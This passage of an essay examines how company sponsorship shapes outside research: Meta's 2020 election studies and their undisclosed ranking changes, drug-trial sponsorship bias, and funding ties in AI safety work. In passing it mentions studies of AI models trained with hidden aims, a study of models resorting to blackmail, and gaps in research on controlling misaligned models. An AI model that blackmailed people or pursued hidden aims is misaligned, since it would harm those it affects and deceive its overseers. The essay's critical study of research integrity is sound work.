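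Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies that applied to them. Both could be partly true. Someone whose job includes talking to an assessor can still pass on something the rules forbid, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more harshly when the breach is inconvenient. METR published its findings about weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring two weeks after the dismissals, and OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors the month after. This counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour, because a company that wanted to cut off all outside scrutiny would be unlikely to allow either.

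Who is right may not matter much to the employees who remain. They know that three colleagues lost their jobs, and that one colleague says contact with an assessor was the reason. An engineer who is unsure whether a detail is confidential will probably leave it out when talking to an assessor. Apollo or METR would then get less information and couldn't tell how much was missing.

OpenAI's approved list may help a little, because employees on it know that the conversation is permitted, which seems to have been less clear before. But the list doesn't settle which subjects are safe to discuss, and it doesn't help people who aren't on it. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers consider the new programme's conditions unacceptable.

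OpenAI could reduce employees' fear of talking to assessors without giving up any secrets. Assessors are already bound to confidentiality, and OpenAI can redact what they write, so an employee who tells them too much has not made the information public. The company could promise in writing not to discipline anyone for what they tell an embedded assessor in good faith, and let any employee approach the assessors without the company being told. It could still punish someone who took documents home or sent them to a competitor.

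## Meta's 2020 election studies with outside academics

Embedded assessment at AI companies is too new to have much of a track record. The closest precedent is a set of studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, which outside academics carried out with staff of Meta, which owns both platforms. The academics took no money from Meta, had the final say over their papers, and let an independent observer watch them work. But critics later pointed out that Meta had changed Facebook's ranking system during one of the main experiments, and that the resulting paper didn't report the changes.

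### How the project worked

Meta, then called Facebook, announced the project in August 2020. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team and chose its other 15 members. According to Facebook (2020), the company did not select any of the researchers. But Stroud and Tucker both chaired committees at Social Science One, an initiative that gives academics access to Facebook data, and the people they chose also had ties to it. A sceptic could say that Meta had already vetted the researchers, although some of them had criticised the company for years.

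Meta paid for the research but not for the academics' time. Its own researchers helped design the studies and handled the raw data. The academics could check the code and watch by screen share as Meta's staff ran an analysis, but they never had users' individual data on their own computers. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which gives them a salary and access to the raw data. This team turned down the salary to protect its independence, so it did not get that access.

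Meta and the academics pre-registered the studies. They wrote down their hypotheses and methods before the studies began and released these documents with the results. Pre-registration makes it hard to hide an unwelcome result, or to test 50 outcomes and report only the one that looks good.

Meta also accepted limits on its power. It could turn down a proposed study only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). It could review papers before publication and remove confidential or personal information, but it could not reject them. Each paper's lead author was an outside academic who had the final say over the research decisions and the text. Under the original rules, Meta's executives would not see the results until a few weeks before publication.

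### Three months with a chronological feed

Facebook and Instagram normally use an algorithm to decide which posts each user sees first. Many people suspected that this ranking was polarizing Americans, and some suggested returning to a chronological feed, with the newest posts at the top. Andrew Guess of Princeton led an experiment to test this on about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a randomly chosen group on each platform got a chronological feed, while the control group kept the ranked one.

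People who were given a chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, the share of content they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while the share of uncivil content fell by almost half, as Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. But the researchers found no significant change in how far apart participants stood on the issues, how much they disliked the other party, what they knew about the election or whether they voted.

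The researchers interpreted this result cautiously. Three months may be too short to change political attitudes, and people with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose feeds Facebook ranked by algorithm. An election campaign is also a bad time to look for a fall in polarization, because other news is likely to increase it.

Meta was less careful in describing the results. Writing as its president of global affairs, Clegg (2023) said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the first four papers added to evidence against the idea that Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization. Hardly any serious researcher had claimed that they alone did. *Science*, which had published three of the papers, objected to this interpretation, as did the project's observer. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers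 came out, but held it back after Stroud and Tucker protested. The academics' full control over the text of their papers did not extend to how Meta described the results to the public.

### "Independence by permission"

The observer was Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Wagner sat in on about 350 online meetings, interviewed members of the two teams 41 times, and read emails, drafts and the project's governing documents. In a 2023 *Science* article, Wagner judged the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path breaking", but concluded that the project was not a model for others to follow. In Wagner's view, the academics had been independent only "by permission". Guess, by contrast, called the studies "a successful model" for such collaborations.

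Wagner explained the verdict in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. One reason was that Meta limited which experiments the academics could run. They could take away a feature or switch to a simpler feed, but Meta refused when some of them wanted to invent new features that might reduce polarization. The experiments therefore could not show whether such features would work.

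Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments on the platforms, and told Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects. As a result, the first headlines were favourable to the company. There were also legitimate reasons to start with the experiments, which are quicker to analyse than studies that combine several kinds of data and are popular with leading journals. The academics agreed to the plan. Wagner thought the evidence was consistent with either a wish for favourable coverage or these practical reasons, and no later disclosure seems to have settled which was the motive.

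The most important of Wagner's reasons is that the academics didn't always know what to ask. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In one case, the academics asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the paper, one of the academics expressed regret at not having the data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have used network data after all. Another team on the project was working with a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding or a lack of candour. Meta's researchers were eager to help with questions of method, where no secrets were at stake.

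Wagner doubted that academics elsewhere could copy even the project's good features. This team could refuse Meta's money because its members had funds at their own universities to hire research assistants and a public relations firm. Many experts in poorer countries lack such funds.

### The 63 emergency changes

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter published in *Science* in September 2024, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues raised a problem with the experiment on chronological feeds. They pointed out that Meta had made 63 "break-glass" changes around the election. These were emergency measures, many temporary, to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud and other inflammatory material. They altered the ranked feed that the experiment used as its comparison.

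A leaked memo by staff of the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the US Capitol describes 12 of the 63 measures. The public does not know what the other 51 did. Jackson, who helped write the memo, describes several of the 12 in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (2024). One used software to estimate how likely a post was to be hate speech or incitement and reduced its distribution in proportion, so a post rated 60% likely to break the rules would lose 60% of its reach. Another demoted posts containing keywords about election fraud. Facebook turned off the measure on fraud claims on 30 November and the one on hate speech in early December, then restored both after the attack on 6 January. The control group's feed therefore changed at least twice during the experiment, when the measures began and when some of them ended.

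To estimate the effect, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset that Meta had given researchers, which recorded how often users viewed links to news articles. They counted an outlet as untrustworthy if Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources, gave it a mixed or worse rating for factual reporting. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24% lower than in the rest of the surrounding year. Ratings from another service gave similar results.

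In the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. This is the same gap as the rise of more than two thirds, which uses the ranked feed as the baseline. Bagchi and colleagues conclude that a considerable part of the gap may have come from the emergency changes.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how much. Suppose the changes cut the untrustworthy share of the ranked feed by 24% from 3 November on and had no effect on the chronological feed. They would have applied for 51 of the experiment's 91 days, so the average cut over the whole experiment would be about 13%. Without the changes, the gap between the feeds would have been:

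1 − 0.591 / 0.866 ≈ 32%

Even if the cut had applied on all 91 days, the gap would have been about 22%. On these assumptions, the normal algorithm also showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed would have, but the difference was smaller than the paper suggested.

This estimate is uncertain because the two studies measured different things. The experiment counted all posts from sources with at least two misinformation reports, while Bagchi and colleagues counted only links to news sites. They also compared one period with another rather than running an experiment, so other events could have affected the 24% figure. If false stories surged after the election, as seems likely, the changes may have had a larger effect than that figure shows.

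The changes also make the finding on polarization harder to apply to ordinary times. Some of them demoted hate speech, so the control group probably saw less of it than Facebook users normally would. Without the emergency measures, switching to a chronological feed might have removed more hostile content and had a larger effect on how people felt about their opponents, or it might still have had no effect. The experiment can't show which of these would have happened.

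The same problem affects at least one later paper. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) describes an experiment that removed about 70% of the content participants saw from sources that repeatedly publish misinformation, with no measurable effect on their attitudes. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) objects that the control group was already seeing less misinformation than usual. It adds that the study could count only sources the platforms' checks had caught, so the finding that most people saw little misinformation does not cover sources those checks missed.

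### How the academics and Meta replied

The researchers stood by their conclusions. They said the original paper had warned that a different ranking system might have produced different results, and agreed that readers shouldn't apply the findings to algorithms that Facebook used at other times. This is a fair defence of the paper's wording, but a general warning is much less useful than telling readers that the ranking system had changed partway through the experiment.

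Meta told Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, that it had been forthcoming about the emergency measures, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Wagner told Thorp that Facebook had said publicly that it was changing its algorithm, but that the researchers had not discussed the subject widely. Thorp decided that the paper needed no correction, but published an editorial alongside the letter so that readers would learn of the concerns.

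Meta didn't keep the measures' existence secret. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on them in October 2020, during the experiment, and Meta's *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021) discussed them almost two years before the paper appeared. The academics therefore bear some responsibility, since they could have asked for a list and mentioned the changes in the paper. But 12 of their co-authors worked for Meta and were in a much better position to know that the changes mattered.

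Nothing suggests that Meta made the changes to influence the study. The risk of violence after a disputed election was an obvious reason to make them. Bagchi and colleagues are more worried about the precedent. Researchers who pre-register a study commit to a plan and reveal to the company what they will measure, but the company doesn't have to register changes to its own system. A less scrupulous company could improve its algorithm during a study and then change it back.

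The project's main safeguards were designed to stop Meta from suppressing or rewriting results, and they seem to have worked. They did much less to protect against gaps in what the academics knew. Honest researchers with full control of the text can still mislead readers if they don't know that the system they are studying has changed, or don't realise how much the change matters. Requiring Meta to give the whole team a dated list of every major ranking change during the experiment would have prevented most of this problem.

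Bagchi and colleagues could find the problem only because they had other data from Meta, which took no part in their study. Meta has not updated that dataset since 2022. It also did not repeat the election project in 2024, and it shut down another important research tool that August, as Senator Ed Markey complained in a letter to the company. Tucker, who had helped lead the project, has since become interested in experiments that don't need a platform's consent. In *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, he and Allen write that companies rarely agree to collaborate and that later changes to a platform can invalidate the findings of studies done with them.

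### How AI safety research differs

Some outside AI research depends less on the company than the election project did. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* argues that social media is unusual because only the companies hold the data, while academics who study other industries can often produce their own. Anyone can produce data on a released AI model by sending it questions, and a model with public weights stays the same even when its developer updates the product. But a study of how a developer trains or monitors its internal models depends on the company at least as much as the election project did.

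AI researchers can also repeat more of their experiments, because a developer that has kept an old model can let someone test it again, whereas nobody can rerun the 2020 election with the normal algorithm. The tester still has to know which version and safeguards were in use. When Anthropic limited Claude Fable 5's help with AI research without telling users which answers were affected, outside testers were in much the same position as the academics at Meta.

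Pre-registration is harder to use in safety research. Guess and colleagues knew in advance that they wanted to measure polarization, whereas an assessor looking for unexpected behaviour in a model can't list it beforehand. Pre-registration is more useful for thresholds, such as how well a model must do on a biology test to count as dangerous. But outsiders must eventually be able to see the thresholds, and OpenAI did not share its pre-registered ones with METR.

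Social media and AI companies also need to keep different things confidential. Meta's main legitimate concern was its users' privacy, which it could mostly protect by asking for consent and publishing only aggregate results. The finding that a chronological feed didn't change people's politics revealed little about how Facebook's algorithm worked, so Meta risked little by letting the academics write what they liked. A finding about how an AI company trains its models may itself be a trade secret, or help someone misuse the models. Embedded assessors can therefore see more of a company's internal workings than the academics did, but have less freedom to write about them.

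## What studies of industry sponsorship show

The election project was a single case, so it can't show how company involvement affects research in general. To measure the general effect, researchers compare large numbers of studies that had different sponsors. They have done this most thoroughly in medicine, where thousands of trials have much the same purpose, to test whether a treatment works.

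### Drug and device trials

The best-known comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. They collected 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors, and pooled the figures from papers that had measured the same thing.

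Lundh and colleagues express the differences as risk ratios. A risk ratio is the share of one group with some outcome, divided by the share of another group with it. For conclusions that favoured the product, the ratio was 1.34 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 80 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would:

60 × 1.34 ≈ 80

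For results on how well the product worked, the ratio was 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37), which would turn 60 into about 76. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Only four papers had usable data on harms, and the range for that ratio, 0.64 to 2.93, is too wide to support a conclusion.

The review found little sign that companies run worse trials, which would have been an obvious explanation. Company-sponsored studies did about as well as others on how they assigned patients to treatments, how many patients they lost track of, and whether they reported all their outcomes. They did better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment). But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often (risk ratio 0.83). At that ratio, if 90 of 100 independent studies drew conclusions that matched their results, about 75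 of 100 company-sponsored ones would.

Companies may also get better results because they test better drugs. To account for this, Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials that tested the same antidepressants or antipsychotics against each other but had different sponsors. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of those trials, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

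Across all the trials, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved than when it was tested against the same competitors without the manufacturer's involvement. Most of the gap seems to have come from selective publication. Trials were more likely to be published when a manufacturer's drug did well, and the gap shrank once Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data. Differences in dosage, trial length and patients explained little of the gap.

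This helps explain the Cochrane review's findings on quality, because a checklist for published trials can't detect unpublished ones. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register trials in advance, which makes it harder to hide one, and Oostrom found a smaller gap after that. Other rules and attitudes changed around the same time, so registration may not fully explain the change. Oostrom's study also covers only psychiatric drugs.

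### Money without influence

A newer review suggests that a sponsor's influence over a trial matters more than the funding itself. In *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023) pooled eight studies covering 2,725 trials. These studies compared trials of similar treatments, which is fairer than comparing trials of unrelated drugs. Overall, company-funded trials exaggerated the benefit by about 5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

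However, the eight studies measured two different things. Those that looked only at who paid for a trial found no exaggeration, while those that looked at whether the funder could have influenced the trial found that trials open to such influence exaggerated the benefit by about 12%, with an uncertainty range of 3% to 21%. Nejstgaard and colleagues planned this distinction before they saw the data, but they want others to confirm the result.

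Companies that fund medical trials usually take part in the research too. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, cites a survey of 200 trials that companies had funded in full. The funder had helped to design 87% of them, analyse the data in 73% and report the results in 87%. Funders were also usually involved in the highly cited trials that *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that companies funded alone and 80% of those they funded jointly with others. This difference may exist because companies prefer to pay the whole cost of their most promising trials.

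*Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, a larger project by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, may settle the matter with data on 4,936 trials. A preliminary analysis of about a fifth of the data found that company-funded trials exaggerated benefits by around 10%. The main results don't appear to have been published yet. However, 35% of the trials did not report who funded them.

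The size of the effect varies widely between fields. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no link between company funding and the size of benefits in heart trials, but companies had funded 88% of those trials, leaving few independent ones for comparison. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* found that the odds of a favourable conclusion were 16 times higher in papers with ties to the meat industry, after adjusting for study design and quality. The difference is smaller when expressed in percentages. If 30% of independent papers were favourable, odds 16 times higher would mean that about 87% of industry-linked papers were favourable, roughly three times the share.

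Tobacco companies went further than most drug companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note in a 2025 article on technology research that scientists funded by tobacco companies were less likely to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. The companies also promoted research into asbestos as a cause of lung cancer. Coca-Cola similarly funded studies of inactivity and obesity.

### Who gets cited in AI research

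Studies of industry money in computing mostly count grants, ties and citations. They seldom compare what funded and independent researchers concluded, so they can't produce a figure like the Cochrane review's 1.34.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compared large technology companies' funding of AI academics with the tobacco industry's funding of scientists. It found that 59% of papers in top journals about AI's ethical and social implications had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company, as cited in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025). Such ties were therefore common before ChatGPT existed, but the figure doesn't show whether they affected what the papers argued.

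Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues used the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify funders. They counted money from any company they could identify, although their title refers only to the largest. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year of their data.

| Funding | Papers | Median citations | h5-index | h5-index as a share of papers |
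|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 4,801 | 86 | 570 | 12% |
| Public bodies and nonprofits | 25,190 | 44 | 893 | 4% |
| None acknowledged | 19,820 | 10 | 380 | 2% |

The last column, which Gnewuch and Ruas describe as the share of papers with high citation impact, makes for a misleading comparison because each group has a different citation threshold. The threshold is the group's h5-index, the largest number *h* for which *h* of its papers from the past five years have at least *h* citations each. About 12% of company-funded papers had at least 570 citations, while about 4% of those with public or nonprofit funding had at least 893. The second threshold is higher because that group was larger. Median citations don't have this problem, and the median for company-funded papers is still about twice as high.

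Company money may not be the reason company-funded papers are cited more. Companies often support researchers who are already well known, and they pay for software tools that thousands of other papers cite. Gnewuch and Ruas also found only a weak correlation (0.133) between funding type and citations. They interpret this as 13.3% of the variation in citations, but the usual method is to square the correlation, which gives less than 2%.

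The claim that company-funded research is more insular has less support. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers about two percentage points more than the average paper did. But the equivalent gap was even larger for publicly funded papers and for unfunded papers, so it is hard to argue from these data that company funding makes research unusually insular.

### Undisclosed ties in social media research

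These counts rely on researchers to acknowledge their funders. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, checked how often researchers do so. For 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, they searched public records for each author's ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. An author had a tie if they had worked for one of these companies, received money from it or collaborated with its staff within the journal's disclosure period, which is three to five years.

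About half the papers (49%) had at least one author with such a tie, but only 20% of them revealed one. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had an author with such a tie. Only 21% of authors had any ties, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration.

Some editors and reviewers had ties too. Editors with a recent tie handled about a third of the papers whose academic editor was known, and none of the published papers disclosed this. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also estimated how many anonymous reviewers had ties, and concluded that at most one paper in five had no ties among its authors, editor and reviewers. That estimate is less certain than the others because it relies on 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named.

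A tie in this study could be weak. An author who had once written a paper with a Microsoft employee might count as having one, even if the new paper was about Facebook. But the search also missed many ties. When the researchers compared public records with editors' CVs, they found the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

The finding most relevant to AI safety is that company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. The first topic tends to put responsibility on users and the second on the company. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether the companies changed researchers' interests or just supported researchers who already preferred the first topic. They also did not test whether authors with ties reached different conclusions from other authors on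 the same topic.

The same four researchers' 2025 article relies on examples rather than systematic measurement, but one example shows how a choice of method can favour a company. In part of Meta's 2020 election project, the project's researchers tested what happened when people stopped using the platform, and found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump. If leaving had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 1.5% of the time. The researchers then corrected for having tested many outcomes, which raised the figure to 7.6%. Because this was above the usual 5% limit, they did not count the effect as significant.

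Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta's earlier research on the benefits of Facebook for wellbeing had used a limit of 10%, under which the effect on voting would have counted. The correction was good practice, and outside academics had the final say over the election study's methods. But a company that consistently held evidence of harm to a stricter standard than evidence of benefit would publish more good news than bad without making a false statement.

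### What safety and ethics researchers think

Interviews can reveal worries that don't show up in citation data. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them to learn why the field does so few studies with human participants. Company influence came up only in passing.

Several interviewees doubted that companies' research was rigorous or neutral. A policy manager at a nonprofit objected that much of the evidence comes from companies with a business incentive to make their models look "extremely robust". Others valued the companies' data and talent, and one wanted them to follow more academic standards when they do risky research.

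The interviews also suggest how a funder can influence research through the wording of a grant programme. One interviewee had to abandon a study, costing about $300,000, of how people work with AI, whereas another estimated that a computational paper costs under $1,000. Bo and colleagues argue that grants aimed at technical problems, such as OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the UK government's Alignment Project, discourage people from proposing studies with human participants. Because a government institute runs the Alignment Project, commercial motives alone can't explain this preference for technical work.

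The study can't show how common these views are among people whom companies fund, because the researchers recruited mainly through one conference and only one interviewee worked in industry. They also did not investigate whether a sponsor had ever affected anyone's work.

### Would a funded group tell a developer to stop?

The result a manufacturer wants from a drug trial is obvious, but the results an AI developer wants from safety research are harder to guess. A developer would like its own models to look safe, yet Anthropic advertises its fellowship with alarming findings about AI models. A developer would probably most dislike a finding that it should stop, for example by abandoning a model or halting the training of more capable ones.

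Safety groups may avoid work that points towards this conclusion if their money comes from developers, their foundations or their shareholders. Suppose a small nonprofit can afford one new project. It could build a better tool for monitoring AI agents or examine whether its main funder has good enough safeguards to justify training its next model. Its director might choose the tool to protect next year's budget, even if the funder never asked for that.

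Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite cigarette filters as a partly effective remedy whose benefits the industry exaggerated. Filters gave smokers a reason to keep smoking and companies a reason to keep selling cigarettes. If AI safety research produced only similarly partial remedies, it might help developers to continue when they ought to stop. The comparison is unfair to safety methods that work well, but it shows how a developer could be generous to safety researchers and still distort the field.

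The dependence also extends to donors with financial ties to AI companies. Anthropic named Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the investors in its first large funding round, announced in 2021. Schmidt's philanthropic organisation and Tallinn later backed the AI Safety Fund, and Moskovitz has long been a main source of money for Coefficient Giving, Epoch AI's largest donor. Some of these investors may since have sold their shares or given them away. The OpenAI Foundation also owns a stake in OpenAI, so it would have less to give if the company's value fell. Developers' employees can also be wealthy donors, and METR is concerned enough about this to refuse their donations.

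A financial interest doesn't always determine what a donor supports. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Tallinn signed it even though he had invested in Anthropic, which was developing such systems. Grantees may therefore feel free to criticise companies in which a donor has invested if they know the donor's views, but they will probably be more careful if they have to guess.

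### Why a developer might want bad news

One reply to the worry is that developers gain from finding real faults. A model that deceives its users or helps criminals is bad for business, so a company has good reason to pay people to find such behavior early. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) identifies three such incentives: a better reputation, compliance with regulation, and more useful products.

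They also sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest category, with 39% of the papers, was about making better use of human feedback in training, which also tends to make a chatbot more helpful. None dealt mainly with risks from interactions between AI systems or with methods for controlling a misaligned model.

Delaney and colleagues thought companies were unlikely to become much more interested in "model organisms", models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. Only one of the 80 papers they surveyed was about these. But Anthropic has since trained a model with a hidden aim and supported further work of this kind, so companies can fill a gap in their research even when their incentives to do so look weak. The survey covers companies' own papers and provides little evidence about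 the outside work they fund. It was also limited to technical research on safe development, so a paper on whether a company should stop development would not have counted.

Companies have an incentive to find faults, but mostly ones they can fix, and it encourages them to learn about problems rather than publish them. Drug companies benefit from learning early that a drug doesn't work, because they can stop spending money on it. Oostrom's evidence suggests that this benefit did not make them, or the researchers they funded, equally keen to publish disappointing trials.

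Another reply is that other funding is scarce. If every safety researcher refused money with any link to a developer, many projects would not happen, and a somewhat biased field may be better than a tiny one. Despite their criticism, Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not want universities and technology companies to separate completely. They think collaboration can give academics data they couldn't otherwise get and help their ideas reach products.

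This is a good argument for taking the money, but scarcity also makes taking it riskier. Unlike a group with five funders, a group with a single funder can't risk losing it, and will know this when it chooses its next project. Few safety groups have as much money from other donors as METR does.

### Topic bias and false results

A third reply is that a biased choice of topic is much less serious than a false result. Subliminal learning is real whether or not Anthropic paid the people who discovered it, and others can repeat the experiment. A funder that supports only convenient topics may still produce many true and useful findings.

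Funding can skew a body of research even when each paper is honest, and policymakers often rely on the whole body. Suppose 95 of 100 papers were about making the next model safer and five were about whether anyone should build it. A reader could easily conclude that experts consider the second question unimportant, when it was rarely studied because few people would pay for the research. *The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)*, a guide for people who review medical evidence, describes this kind of influence as well documented for the food, tobacco, gambling and drug industries.

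The two problems also need different remedies. Researchers can correct a false result by repeating the study or examining the data. A neglected question needs funding from someone without a stake in the answer. A government or an independent donor could provide it without finding fault with any company-funded paper.

### Nobody has measured the bias in AI safety

No study appears to have tested whether developer-funded and independent researchers reach different conclusions about AI safety. The closest work, by Strauss and colleagues, compared the topics of company and university papers but not their conclusions. It found that both groups of papers neglected high-stakes uses of AI. The figures from medicine, such as the risk ratio of 1.34 for drugs and devices, are a reason to look for a similar bias in AI safety research, but they can't be used to estimate how large any bias is.

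Strauss and colleagues identified more than 1,000 papers on safety and reliability, which is probably enough for a basic comparison of independent and developer-funded work. If 60% of independent papers and 80% of developer-funded ones reached conclusions that suited the developer, as in the drug example, researchers would need about 80 papers of each kind to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the true figures were 60% and 70%, they would need about 350 of each.

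Deciding what counts as favourable would be harder. The Anthropic fellows' study of blackmail, for example, could count either way. Several people could rate how each finding would affect the developer's freedom to train and sell its models, without being told who had funded the work. Even then, if many of the supposedly independent researchers had received undisclosed company money, the two groups would look more alike than they really are.

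Oostrom's method would give a more convincing answer. Teams with different funders could run the same test on the same released model, with the same settings and computing power. The two scores for OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath don't provide this comparison, because more than the tester changed between them. For unreleased models, the method wouldn't work if the developer chose which teams got access, since no group in the comparison would be independent of the developer.

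Researchers would also need to know about unpublished work. Medicine has public registries of trials, but AI safety has no equivalent list of developer-funded projects. Without one, a study of published papers could miss selective publication, the main cause of the bias that Oostrom found in drug trials.
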